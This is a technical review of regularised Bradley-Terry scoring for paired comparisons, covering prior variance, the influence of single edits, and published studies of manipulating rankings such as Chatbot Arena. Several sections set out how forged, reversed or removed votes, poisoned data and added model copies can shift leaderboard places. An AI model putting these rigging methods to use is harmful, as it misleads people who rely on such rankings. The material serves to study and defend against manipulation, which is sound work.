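Shrinkage adds bias but reduces noise, so some shrinkage usually makes scores more accurate. In *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, Varin and Firth (2024) simulated tournaments of 20 to 60 items, fitted scores to the early rounds and predicted the later ones. With 20 items and few rounds to fit, maximum likelihood predicted worse than treating all items as equally strong. A tuned ridge penalty predicted best of the methods compared in every setting, though its advantage narrowed as the data grew.

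Fageot and colleagues ran a similar test of the uniform model. They drew 500 true scores from a normal distribution with variance 1, compared each pair of items with probability 0.2, and measured the squared error of the estimates relative to the squared size of the true scores. They varied σ² and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. A little regularisation gave slightly lower error than none. The gain was probably small because each item had about 100 comparisons, which supply roughly 25 times as much curvature as a prior with σ² = 1. The simulation had no attacker, and its data came from the same model the estimator assumed.

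They conjecture that the best prior variance equals the variance of the true scores, and leave the question open. A simplified calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose that an unregularised score equals the truth plus independent noise of variance v, and that the true scores have mean zero and variance V. A Gaussian prior multiplies the unregularised score by s = σ²/(σ² + v), so the expected squared error is

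(1 − s)² · V + s² · v.

The first term is the error that shrinkage introduces, and the second is the error from the noise that remains. Their sum is smallest when σ² = V, as the conjecture predicts. The argument is exact for the Gaussian GBT model, where the MAP estimate is also the posterior mean, and no estimator has a smaller expected squared error than the posterior mean. In other GBT models, the MAP estimate and the posterior mean can differ, and the conjecture is still open.

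The same calculation can include an attacker. If tampering shifts the unregularised score by d, in a direction unrelated to the true score, the second term becomes s² · (v + d²), and the best prior variance falls to

σ² = V · v/(v + d²).

An attack as large as the typical noise (d² = v) halves the best prior variance σ². The best prior is therefore tighter under attack, but how tight depends on the size of the attack, which the site's operators don't know.

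### Converting between σ² and λ

Software rarely asks for a prior variance. It asks for a penalty strength, usually called λ, and the conventions differ:

| What the software minimises | Prior variance |
|---|---|
| Total loss + (λ/2) · Σθ² (Varin and Firth) | 1/λ |
| Total loss + λ · Σθ² (Glickman) | 1/(2λ) |
| Average loss over N records + (λ/2) · Σθ² | 1/(Nλ) |

The last row uses the convention of glmnet, a widely used package for penalised regression. Multiplying its objective by N turns the average loss into the total loss and the penalty into (Nλ/2) · Σθ², which must equal Σθ²/(2σ²). The variances in the table are on the scale of the fitted model. Dividing by 4 converts a variance on the usual logistic scale to the GBT value.

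In the baseball example, cross-validation with glmnet selected λ = 0.01. With N = 2,430, the prior variance is 0.041 on the logistic scale and 0.010 on the GBT scale, close to the 0.0125 that the phantom player implies. Treating this λ as a penalty on the total loss would give a prior variance of 100 instead of 0.041.

Under the averaging convention, a fixed λ means a prior that tightens as N grows. The worst-case limit for changing a record then falls in proportion to 1/N, but the bias remains. If people keep comparing the same items, the data and the penalty grow together, so the scores stay shrunken by the same proportion. With a fixed σ² instead, the bias vanishes as N grows, but the limit does not fall. If N grows because new items arrive, with ten comparisons each, a fixed λ produces even more bias, since σ² falls while the evidence per item stays the same, and all the scores shrink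 towards zero.

This would matter for Tournesol, which fits scores for each contributor separately. Hoang and colleagues report over 10,000 active users and over 190,000 comparisons, or about 19 comparisons per user. If Tournesol used an average loss with the same λ for everyone, a contributor with 1,900 comparisons would get a prior variance 100 times smaller than one with 19.

Averaging also lets an attacker lower the prior variance σ² for every item by adding junk comparisons between two obscure items, because these increase N. Doubling the number of records this way halves σ².

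### Tuning σ² on data that an attacker can touch

When a site estimates σ² from the comparisons, which the resilience theorem doesn't cover, an edit can change the prior and so affect every score at once. Changing σ² from σ₁² to σ₂² moves the scores by at most

‖θ‖ · |1 − σ₂²/σ₁²|,

where θ is the estimate under σ₁². (The proof is the same as for an edit: divide the change in gradient by the curvature.) For 500 items with a variance of 1, ‖θ‖ is about 22, so a 10% change in σ² could move the scores by up to 2.2. Unlike the limit for an edit, this one grows with the number of items.

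In ordinary regression, a few records can completely change the selected penalty strength. Hellton, Lingjærde and De Bin (2019), in *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter*, varied the weight of single records in cross-validation for ridge regression. One of their datasets has body measurements of 252 men, including one whose measurements are far from everyone else's. Giving his record three to four times its normal weight, which is roughly like entering it that many times, drove the selected penalty to zero. Hellton et al. call records that lower the penalty expanders and records that raise it shrinkers. A shrinker can look ordinary, so a filter for outliers could miss it.

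Varin and Firth's tuning formula suggests that preference data are no safer than body measurements, even though comparisons have a largest value and body measurements don't. The formula uses every pair of comparisons that share an item. A pair is concordant if the item won both or lost both, and discordant if it won one and lost one. Concordant pairs are common when items differ greatly in strength. With c concordant and d discordant pairs, the formula sets τ = (c − d)/(c + d) and s = sin(πτ/2), and estimates the prior variance as s/(1 − 2s), which becomes infinite at τ = 1/3.

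Suppose that 100 items have ten comparisons each, giving 500 records and 4,500 couples, of which 2,475 are concordant. The formula gives a prior variance of 0.23 on its own scale. An attacker then invents an item and records 50 wins for it over 50 different opponents with balanced records. These wins form 1,225 concordant couples with each other, and the estimated variance rises tenfold to 2.28. With 62 fake wins, τ passes 1/3 and the penalty disappears. The scores are then maximum likelihood scores, and the fake item's score is infinite because it has never lost. Varin and Firth suggest a small-sample adjustment that adds one imaginary couple of each kind per item, but this raises the number of wins needed only from 62 to 64.

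Tightening the prior is harder. If the attacker gives the invented item 25 wins and 25 losses instead, the estimated variance falls from 0.23 to 0.14.

Researchers in differential privacy found the same problem. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, trained a classifier on 40 artificial data points and then added eight outliers. Without the outliers, giving the data more weight relative to the penalty only reduced accuracy. With them, accuracy was highest at a weight of about 8, so the selected weight revealed whether the outliers were present. A privacy guarantee for each training run therefore doesn't cover the choice between runs. They propose making every run private and choosing the number of runs at random, which can limit the total privacy loss to twice that of a single run.

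For poisoning, the most direct evidence comes from Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*. They trained classifiers to tell apart two kinds of image, such as aeroplanes and frogs, while an attacker with full knowledge of the system replaced up to 35% of the 5,000 training images. They compared several ways to set the penalty for logistic regression:

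| Penalty | Without poisoning | With heavy poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accurate | Error rises sharply |
| Tuned once on clean data | Accurate | Error rises sharply |
| Fixed at a very high value | Less accurate | Error rises moderately |
| Tuned on a small trusted set | Accurate | Error rises moderately |

In the last row, the defender trains on the poisoned images but picks the penalty that works best on 500 or 1,000 images known to be clean. The selected penalty rose with the share of poisoned data and then levelled off, which agrees with the formula for the best σ² under attack. Ordinary cross-validation can't replace the clean images, because its validation folds are also poisoned. A larger clean set wasn't always better, since the attacker in these experiments could see it and use it to design the poison.

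These are image classifiers, and the attacker could alter thousands of pixels, so the numbers don't transfer to preference scores, though the lesson about trusted data probably does. The resilience limit doesn't automatically cover this procedure, because the selected penalty still depends on the poisoned training data. The limit holds exactly as stated only if a site chooses σ² from trusted comparisons alone, or by judgement, and then leaves it fixed. Tournesol's developers chose their setting by comparing the distributions of scores that different settings produced.

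*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) also finds a trade-off in neural networks. It tests a penalty on gradients against attackers who plant a small L-shaped pattern in training images. A stronger penalty made the attack less successful but always lowered accuracy on clean test images. Training for 450 passes through the data instead of 90 raised accuracy on the training images but also made the poison more effective.

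## When do the data, rather than the prior, limit an edit?

The worst-case limit includes only the curvature from the prior. Comparisons also add curvature, and once an item has enough comparisons, changing σ² barely affects how far an edit moves its score.

Take an item that people have compared k times with opponents whose scores other data hold fixed. Its score θ satisfies

θ/σ² + Σ Φ'(θ − θ_b) = Σ r_ab.

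If one comparison rises slightly, θ must rise until the left side has grown by the same amount. The left side grows at the rate 1/σ² + ΣΦ'', so when all k margins are equal, the score moves by

1/(1/σ² + kΦ'')

per unit of r. With binary comparisons, Φ'' is 1 at a margin of zero and about 0.0099 at a margin of 3, which gives these movements:

| Comparisons | Margin 0, σ² = 1 | Margin 0, σ² = 100 | Margin 3, σ² = 1 | Margin 3, σ² = 100 |
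|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The prior matters most for items with few comparisons. A hundredfold change in σ² doubles the score's movement when there is one even comparison, but has no visible effect when there are 100.

Lopsided comparisons supply much less curvature than even ones. At a margin of 3, 100 records together supply a curvature of about 1, the same as a single even record. Under the uniform root law, graded comparisons lose curvature more slowly as the margin grows, and they supply more than binary ones once it passes about 1.3.

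### The comparison graph as an electrical network

In most datasets the opponents move too, so a change in one comparison spreads through the whole list. Write x_c for the influence of r_ab on item c, meaning the rate at which θ_c changes as r_ab rises. Differentiating every item's score equation gives one linear equation per item:

x_c/σ² + Σ_d w_cd(x_c − x_d) = 1 if c is a, −1 if c is b, and 0 otherwise.

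The weight w_cd is Φ''(θ_c − θ_d), counted once for each record of c and d, and zero if there is none. In matrix form the solution is

x = H⁻¹(e_a − e_b), with H = I/σ² + L.

Here e_a is the vector with 1 in position a and 0 elsewhere, so e_a − e_b pushes a up and b down by equal amounts. I is the identity matrix. L is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, in which items are points and comparisons are links. L has each item's total weight on the diagonal and −w_cd in the other entries. H is the curvature of the loss in every direction, from the prior and data combined, and its inverse converts the push into changes in the scores.

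These are also the equations of an electrical circuit. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) uses the same analogy for maximum likelihood scores. Each item is a terminal, and each comparison is a wire whose conductance is its weight. A Gaussian prior adds a wire of conductance 1/σ² from every terminal to the ground. If one unit of current enters at a and leaves at b, the voltages are the influences. The current crosses from a to b with little voltage where comparisons are plentiful, but where they are scarce or lopsided, much of it goes through the ground and the prior determines the voltages.

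The voltage difference x_a − x_b is the effective resistance between a and b, and it equals the change in their margin per unit of r_ab. Han and colleagues prove that this resistance is close to 1/k_a + 1/k_b, where k_a and k_b are the items' numbers of comparisons, if the graph is well connected and has at most one link per pair, each of weight 1. For a newcomer with 5 comparisons and an established item with 1,000, the resistance is about 0.2, nearly all of it from the newcomer's term, 1/5.

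Adding a wire never raises the resistance between any two terminals. Honest comparisons between other items therefore help make a margin harder to move, unless they widen margins and so weaken the existing wires.

Han and colleagues show that, for large graphs that satisfy a connectivity condition, the error in the estimated margin between two items is approximately normal, with variance equal to the effective resistance R between them. The standard error is therefore √R, and reversing one binary comparison between the items moves their margin by about 2R. If each item has 100 even comparisons, R is about 0.02, so the reversal moves the margin by about 0.04, while the standard error is about 0.14. For such items, one edit is small compared with the existing uncertainty.

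### Many comparisons can still leave a weak link

The number of comparisons is a poor guide when they all stay inside one group. Suppose that a site has 100 French videos and 100 English ones, with so many comparisons within each language that each group moves as a block. Only one comparison, a binary one between otherwise equal videos, connects the two languages. With σ² = 50, the common shift x of the French group solves

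100x/50 + tanh(2x) = 1,

so x is about 0.26, and the English group shifts by −0.26. Reversing the one connecting record moves all 200 scores by 0.52. The comparisons within each language fix the margins there very firmly, but they add no curvature when one whole group shifts against the other.

A record's leverage, its weight times the effective resistance between its two items a and b, measures how much the fit depends on that record. In the circuit, it is the share of the current from a to b that flows through the record's own wire. A leverage near 1 means that the current has hardly any other route. A formula in Han and colleagues' paper implies that, without a prior, the leverages in a connected graph of n items add up to n − 1, so the average falls as records accumulate.

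A leaderboard with 64 models and 57,477 votes has an average leverage of about 0.1%. If 20 videos are connected by only 19 comparisons, the minimum possible, each comparison is the only link between two parts of the graph and has a leverage of 1. Sparse data are normal in Tournesol's separate fits, which average about 19 comparisons each.

### Why a limit for every dataset must rest on the prior

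A guarantee that holds for every dataset must cover those whose comparisons supply almost no curvature, for example because there are few records or because all the records are lopsided.

An extreme example shows that the data may not limit an edit at all, even when the prior is weak. Let comparisons be binary and σ² = 50. Suppose plentiful data keep some strong items at a score of 1,000 and some weak items at −1,000, which is possible with enough intermediate tiers. Item a has beaten two of the strong items, item b has lost to two of the weak ones, and a has beaten b.

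Each of a's two upsets exceeds its expected value by 2, and its win over b was practically certain, so a scores 50 · (2 + 2) = 200. By symmetry, b scores −200. If the comparison between a and b is reversed, the new result falls short of its expected value by 2, so a drops to 50 · (2 + 2 − 2) = 100 and b rises to −100. Because a still leads b by 200, the reversed record supplies no curvature at the new scores either.

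Both scores have moved by 100 and the Euclidean distance is 141, which is the sharpened limit of 2√2 · r_max · σ² for this prior. The same construction works for any σ² if the ladder is long enough, so no tighter limit on the Euclidean distance can hold for every dataset.

Real datasets rarely look like this, and assuming that they don't makes it possible to prove tighter limits. Han and colleagues assume that the true scores stay within a range κ, because on the usual logistic scale a comparison's weight can fall by a factor of up to e^κ as the gap between the two items' scores grows. They also assume that the graph is well connected. These assumptions are reasonable for studying accuracy, but a site that relies on them for security must ensure that an attacker can't break them, for instance by creating new items with few comparisons.

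### Why favouring an item always raises its score

The linear equations also show why raising r_ab always raises θ_a, which is Theorem 2 in the original GBT paper. Adding up the equations for all items shows that the influences sum to zero. For the item c with the largest influence, every difference x_c − x_d is at least zero. If c were not a, the right side of its equation would be 0 or −1, so x_c could not be positive. Every influence would then have to be zero, and the equation for a would become 0 = 1. So a has the largest influence, and it is positive.

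Beyond the theorem, this argument also implies that raising r_ab raises a's score relative to every other item's and, by symmetry, lowers b's score relative to every other item's. The remaining items' scores can move either way, depending on whether they are more closely connected to a or to b.

The original proof by Fageot and colleagues uses properties of matrices like H. In their 2025 paper on monotonicity, they give another proof using a random walk and extend the result to repeated comparisons of the same pair. At each item, the walk either stops, with a probability proportional to 1/σ², or moves to another item, with a probability proportional to the weight of the link to that item. The influence of r_ab on θ_c is σ² times the difference between the probability that a walk starting at a stops at c and the probability that one starting at b does.

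x_a is positive because a walk from b may stop before it reaches a, so it is less likely to end at a than a walk that starts there. When comparisons outweigh the prior, both walks travel so far before stopping that their starting points hardly matter, and the two probabilities in the formula nearly cancel.

Flipping a binary comparison changes it from −1 to 1, whereas an influence measures the effect of a small change. The loss is defined for every value in between, so adding up the influences over that range gives the total movement, which is positive because each influence is positive. This guarantee requires each item to have its own score and can fail for models that compute scores from shared item features.

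### Expected results and surprises

Adding a record requires a little more care because it changes the curvature as well as the slope. Imagine giving the new record a weight λ that grows gradually from 0 to 1. At each moment, the scores move at the rate

(r_ab − Φ'(θ_a − θ_b)) · H⁻¹(e_a − e_b),

where H now includes λ times the curvature of the new record. The first factor is the surprise, the amount by which the new comparison exceeds its expected value. If it is zero at the start, nothing moves. If it is positive, a rises relative to b, which raises the expected comparison and shrinks the surprise. The surprise can't change sign on the way, because the movement would stop when it reached zero. So the sign of the surprise under the old scores settles whether θ_a rises or falls.

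This holds only for a's score, and the opposite holds for b's. Proposition 8 of the original GBT paper instead states it as an inequality between whole lists of scores, as if every score rose after a favourable surprise. That is impossible because the scores sum to zero before and after.

The less likely a result is under the model, the more it moves an item's score. Suppose an item has 18 wins and 2 losses against opponents with scores fixed at zero, with binary comparisons and σ² = 1. Its score is 0.98. One more win raises it by 0.025, while one more loss lowers it by 0.155, about six times as much. An attacker promoting an item therefore gains little from recording wins over opponents it already beats easily, and much more from recording wins over opponents with much higher scores.

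An honest vote for a low-ranked model over a high-ranked one affects the fitted scores as much as a fake vote for the same result. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* found that the votes that mattered most to first place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard were two losses by the second-placed model to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

A record that exactly matches its expected value moves no scores but still adds curvature, so later edits move the scores less. After promoting an item, an attacker could therefore add graded comparisons that agree with its new score, which would make the promotion harder for honest raters to undo.

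### Computing influences on a real dataset

It would be slow to refit the model once for every record to find the most influential ones. One fit and one linear system are enough to estimate every record's effect on a chosen score:

1. Fit the scores, then compute Φ' and Φ'' at the margin of each record.
2. Build H by putting 1/σ² on the diagonal and adding the weights of the comparisons.
3. Solve Hv = e_c for the item c of interest. To study the margin between c and d instead, solve Hv = e_c − e_d.
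4. For each record of a and b, multiply v_a − v_b by the change that the edit makes to the slope: r' − r_ab for a changed value, r' − Φ' for an addition, and Φ' − r_ab for a removal.

This works because H is symmetric, so a push at a and b has the same effect on item c as a push at c has on the difference between a and b. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* used such estimates to check a leaderboard with about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a laptop.

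Step 4 ignores the change in curvature when a record is added or removed. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the estimate by 1 + h for an added record and by 1 − h for a removed one, where h is the record's leverage. The correction is negligible at an average leverage of 0.1%, but it matters when data are sparse. For example, if an item has one win and one loss against opponents fixed at zero, with σ² = 10, Step 4 predicts that removing the loss will raise its score from 0 to 0.48. The corrected estimate is 0.91, and a refit gives 1.32.

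The correction does nothing for reversals, which leave the record's own curvature unchanged. Yet they can be where the estimate is furthest out, because the other records lose or gain curvature as the score moves. Consider an item with 100 wins out of 100 against opponents fixed at zero, with σ² = 100:

| Edit | First-order estimate | Actual movement |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse one of the 100 wins | −21.1 | −1.94 |
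| Change that loss back to a win | +0.50 | +1.94 |

Before the first edit, the score is 4.23 and the wins are so predictable that they supply hardly any curvature. After it, the score is 2.29, where the same opponents supply about 47 times as much. The estimate treats curvature as constant at its starting value, so it is far too large for the move from 4.23 to 2.29 and far too small for the move back.

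Adding up estimates for several records can likewise understate their combined effect. If the item has 98 wins and 2 losses, the first-order estimate for removing both losses is a rise of 0.50. Removing one loss raises the score by 0.34, but removing both leaves the item unbeaten and raises its score by 2.28. Oyarhoseini and colleagues warn that their estimates are local and may be less accurate for large sets of edits. When they remove all of a model's comparisons at once, they sum the individual estimates and then take a correction step using the curvature of the remaining data.

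The safest use of influences is therefore to choose candidate records and then refit the model without them, as both leaderboard papers do. The refit measures the effect of those particular edits, but it can't rule out a larger effect from another set, because the influence estimates may have ranked the most damaging records too low to be chosen.

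## Does a small change in scores mean a stable ranking?

Readers of a leaderboard or a list of recommended videos mostly see an order, and a tiny change in scores can make two items swap places. If the gap between two items' scores is wide enough, the worst-case limit on score changes still guarantees their order.

### What the limit certifies

Suppose that a leads b. One edit moves each score by at most 2 · r_max · σ², so it narrows the margin by at most twice that amount. The lead therefore survives any k edits if

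θ_a − θ_b > 4 · r_max · σ² · k.

Using the constant that Fageot and colleagues published would double the right-hand side. If the items in tenth and eleventh place satisfy the condition, no set of k edits can change which items are in the top ten, because every other pair with one item in the top ten and one outside it is at least as far apart.

Few pairs meet this condition under an ordinary prior. With binary comparisons and σ² = 1, a pair's order is guaranteed to survive one edit only if the margin is above 4. At a margin of 4, the odds that a beats b are already about 3,000 to 1. With Tournesol's σ² of 50, the margin must exceed 200. A video that won 19 comparisons at full strength, each against a different video with no other comparisons, would score only about 32 above them. A pair that fails the condition may still be hard to reverse, since the limit doesn't account for the curvature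 that comparisons add.

Only an edit to a direct comparison of a and b can move the margin between them by the full 4 · r_max · σ². The rows of the inverse curvature matrix sum to σ², and its off-diagonal entries are at most σ²/2, so an edit to a comparison between a and a third item moves the margin by at most 3 · r_max · σ², and an edit to a comparison between two other items moves it by at most 2 · r_max · σ². Votes on other items can therefore also change the order of a and b, and attackers can exploit this.

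### Why a smaller σ² need not make the order safer

Lowering σ² reduces the margin that the condition requires, but it also shrinks the margins themselves. For a tiny σ², as noted earlier, the score equation reduces to

θ_a ≈ σ² · Σ_b r_ab.

With binary comparisons, the sum is the item's net wins (wins minus losses). A very strong prior therefore ranks items by net wins, and the margin between a and b is σ² times the difference in their net wins. σ² then cancels from both sides of the condition, so a keeps its lead after k edits if its net wins exceed b's by more than 4k, however small σ² is.

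Suppose that a has beaten b and four other items, while b has beaten the same four items and lost to a. Their net wins are 5 and 3. Reversing the comparison between a and b exchanges their records, so b then leads by exactly the margin that a had before. If the scores of the four other items are fixed at zero, the margins are as follows:

| σ² | Margin of a over b | Margin needed to survive one edit |
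|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 4 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 200 |

At σ² = 0.01, the reversal moves each score by only 0.019, and the order changes all the same.

When raters have compared every pair equally often, σ² has no effect on the order at all. Let N_a be the net wins of item a and n the number of comparisons per pair. Each score then satisfies g(θ_a) = N_a, where

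g(t) = t/σ² + n · Σ_c Φ'(t − θ_c)

and the sum runs over all items. (An item's comparison with itself adds nothing, since Φ'(0) = 0.) The function g is the same for every item and always rises, so the item with more net wins has the higher score under any prior. The number of reversals needed to overturn a lead is then also the same under any prior.

Suppose ten closely matched models play each other 100 times per pair, and model a finishes with 20 more net wins (wins minus losses) than model b. Changing one of model a's wins over model b to a loss cuts the lead by 4, so five such changes produce a tie and a sixth puts model b ahead.

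| σ² | Margin of a over b | Edits certified | Reversals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 4 | 6 |

With a smaller σ², the site can prove that its ranking withstands more edited or poisoned data, up to nearly the true limit, but the ranking itself becomes no harder to overturn.

When items have unequal numbers of comparisons, a very strong prior also changes the ranking, usually for the worse. Suppose one item has 60 wins and 40 losses and another has 15 wins and no losses, all against opponents whose scores are fixed at zero. With σ² = 1, the unbeaten item scores 1.48 and the 60–40 item scores 0.20. With σ² = 0.001, the unbeaten item scores 0.015 and the 60–40 item scores 0.018, because the ranking then follows net wins, and the 60–40 item has 20 to the unbeaten item's 15. Net wins don't depend on how strong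 the opponents were, so under such a prior an attacker gains as much from a fake win over the weakest item as from one over the strongest.

### Removing a handful of votes

The certificate gives a number of edits that is too small to change the order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, by Huang, Shen, Wei and Broderick, looks for a small set of edits that changes it. The paper mainly studies Chatbot Arena, a site where users send a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the votes into a leaderboard.

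The paper calls a leaderboard top-k robust at level α if removing a share α of the votes can never change which models hold the first k places. Nobody can check this by brute force. A set of 57,477 votes contains about 1.65 billion pairs of votes, and the number of larger subsets is far greater. So Huang and colleagues use an approximate search followed by an exact check:

1. List the pairs with one model inside the top k and one outside, and start with the pair that has the narrowest margin.
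2. Estimate each vote's influence on that margin, and select the votes that do most to keep the leading model ahead.
3. Remove the selected votes, refit all the scores and see whether the two models have swapped.
4. If they have not, go on to the next pair.

These are the numbers of removals that changed the top place in the refit:

| Dataset | Records | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
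| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

The basketball result shows that this fragility also occurs outside language models and without careless voters. Rankings from AI judges were not consistently more or less fragile than those from human judges. Lower boundaries on the human-voted Chatbot Arena leaderboard were often just as fragile. Changing which models were in the top three took 29 removals, but changing the top five took three, and changing the top ten or the top twenty took one each.

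MT-bench, the most stable, uses 80 curated questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the careful questions and expert judges explain its stability. Another likely reason is that MT-bench ranks only six models, so the scores of neighbouring models are further apart than in a list of 64.

Both votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena were upsets. Huang and colleagues gave the answers to GPT-5.1, which in both cases picked the stronger model's answer as the one a typical user would have preferred. The votes may have been mistakes or unusual tastes. But deleting votes because they look wrong would be risky, since a rule against upsets protects whichever model already leads.

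All these fits use maximum likelihood with no prior, so the resilience theorem doesn't apply to them. A moderate prior would hardly have changed the results, because the Chatbot Arena data contain about 1,800 votes per model, and a prior with σ² = 1 adds only as much curvature to a score as one even comparison.

The test also has limits as a measure of security. It removes existing records instead of adding forged ones, and its search, which is guided by influences, can miss the most damaging set. The numbers in the table are therefore only upper limits on the minimum number of removals needed. For Chatbot Arena, the true minimum is either one or two.

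### Adding and reversing votes

Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the search to reversals and additions in May 2026, again without a prior. They stopped at 5% of each dataset. The additions in this table are those for which the search could choose both the pair and the winner:

| Dataset | Removals | Reversals | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 6 | 21 |
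| NBA basketball | 24 | 15 | 55 |
| Vision Arena | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 46 | None found |
| ATP tennis | 6 | 3 | 9 |

Reversals are the most efficient because each one takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. When two models are evenly matched, this shifts the loss about twice as much as a removal, which fits the 92 removals and 46 reversals for MT-bench.

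A search for removals that change a ranking can miss much smaller sets that would also change it. The second search needed five removals on the same Chatbot Arena votes where Huang and colleagues had needed two, and 179 on WebDev Arena where they had needed 18. Both papers count a win twice and a tie as one win for each side, so the gap probably comes from the searches and not from the scoring. Anyone who had run only the second search on WebDev Arena would have thought its leaderboard about ten times as hard to change as it was. The entries "None found" may likewise mean only that the search missed a set of removals.

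A few edits can move models across a boundary, but they barely change the overall order of a large leaderboard. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. On Chatbot Arena, thirty reversals chosen to do the most damage lowered τ from 1 to about 0.985, meaning that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models swapped. Thirty random reversals had almost no effect. In the tennis data, which has only 278 matches, thirty chosen reversals brought τ close to zero, leaving almost nothing of the original order.

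Removing a whole model from the leaderboard can change the ranking more than any of these edits. Deleting the most influential model and its votes, 6.2% of the Chatbot Arena data, changed the ranks of 28 of the other models, one of them by ten places. Operators routinely remove retired models, so rankings can shift this way without an attack.

### Forged votes in bulk

A Chatbot Arena voter cannot delete or reverse other people's votes or choose which models appear. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated this more realistic attacker in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, using about 1.7 million historical votes for 129 models. They worked offline to avoid contaminating the real leaderboard, and had warned its operators in September 2024.

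The main test added 20,000 dishonest votes, about 1.2% of the total, for each of six target models that started on average at about 92nd place. Cheating only in matches involving the target raised it by about four places, while cheating in every match raised it by about ten. The live site has over 190 models, and only about 1% of random matches include a given target, so the first attacker can rarely cheat. The second also uses votes on other models, which shift the positions of the target's rivals. Even when the target never appeared in the new matches, it gained five or six places.

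Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that every vote they had to remove from Chatbot Arena involved at least one of the two models that swapped ranks. The two findings are compatible. Someone who can pick any record will pick one that involves either of those models, because it has more effect on the margin between them, but someone who has to take whatever match comes up can still gain from many weaker effects.

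Honest votes cast during the attack offered little protection, as adding 100,000 of them reduced the gain by about one place at most. Min and colleagues also tried discarding any vote against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning, based on past scores, but the broader attack still gained six or seven places. This filter also discards honest upsets, which are needed to correct a wrong ranking. Their other defences look for suspicious voters, which raises the question of accounts and identity checks.

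In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of manipulation on a public dataset of over 100,000 votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), covering 55 models. They let the manipulator add up to 10,000 votes or up to ten models.

| Method | Largest gain in places |
|---|---|
| Dishonest votes, each chosen by recomputing the scores | 20 |
| Dishonest votes, chosen by a simple rule | 15 |
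| Honest votes on prompts that suit the target | 15 |
| Extra copies of other models | 15 |
| Extra copies and favourable prompts together | 45 |

These are the largest gains, and most models gained less. With the first method, 23 of the 55 models rose by more than ten places, but those in second to fourth place were hard to move. Gains of two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes.

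Two of the methods require no dishonest votes. If voters keep asking for something that one model does unusually well, such as answers in a particular language, the overall ranking can be misleading even if every vote is sincere. The resilience limit applies to these added votes too, but a check for false votes would not catch them.

Adding copies of other models works as an attack because the Bradley-Terry fit scores each model against all the others. If a new model usually loses to a and beats b, its matches raise a and lower b, though nobody has learned anything new about a and b. Fleisig and colleagues connect this to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. They cite earlier work which found that Bradley-Terry fits implicitly follow this rule. The round robin above is a simple case, since its order depends only on net wins.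 Adding copies is also a very large attack when counted in edits, since the average model in Fleisig and colleagues' data has about 3,600 votes and ten copies of it add some 36,000 records.

One defence gives less weight to wins by models that lose most of their head-to-head contests. It reduced the largest gain due to extra copies from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

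In scaling experiments by Fleisig and colleagues, the number of forged votes needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. LMArena's main text leaderboard has over 5 million votes, so a gain that takes 2,000 forged votes in a dataset of 100,000 votes might take about 100,000 forged votes there. The researchers did not test this on the live site, and their main results assume that the manipulator can tell which models are answering.

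The best predictor of a model's gain from dishonest votes was the number of rivals within 50 points above it on the leaderboard's scale. This also explains why nine additions can change the leader in one study, where only one tiny gap has to be closed, while in others it takes thousands of votes to move a model past ten rivals.

### Is a fragile order just noise?

If two models are practically equal, it hardly matters that a few votes can swap them, since neither order was well founded. Much of the evidence supports this view. Changing the leader on Chatbot Arena took only two removals, but it took 38 after Huang and colleagues deleted all the votes involving the second-placed model, and 63 after they also deleted the votes for the models in third to fifth place. Removing a random 1% of the votes usually left the leader in place. It did so in 77 of 100 trials on Chatbot Arena, where 1% was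 about 575 votes, and in all 100 trials on every other dataset.

But a lead can be statistically significant and still depend on very few votes. Suppose each model has n roughly even comparisons, spread widely over the field. The margin between two models has a standard error of about √(2/n), and reversing one direct comparison between them moves the margin by about 4/n. For n = 1,800, as in the Chatbot Arena data, the standard error is 0.033 and each reversal moves the margin by 0.0022. A lead of two standard errors, which most statisticians would accept as real, disappears after about 30 reversals, or 0.05% of all the votes.

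If the true gap between two models is fixed, the number of reversals needed to close it grows in proportion to the number of votes, n, in line with what Fleisig and colleagues found for forged votes. But more data also makes smaller gaps significant. For a lead that is only just significant, the number of reversals needed grows with the square root of n, so a hundred times as many votes require only ten times as many reversals.

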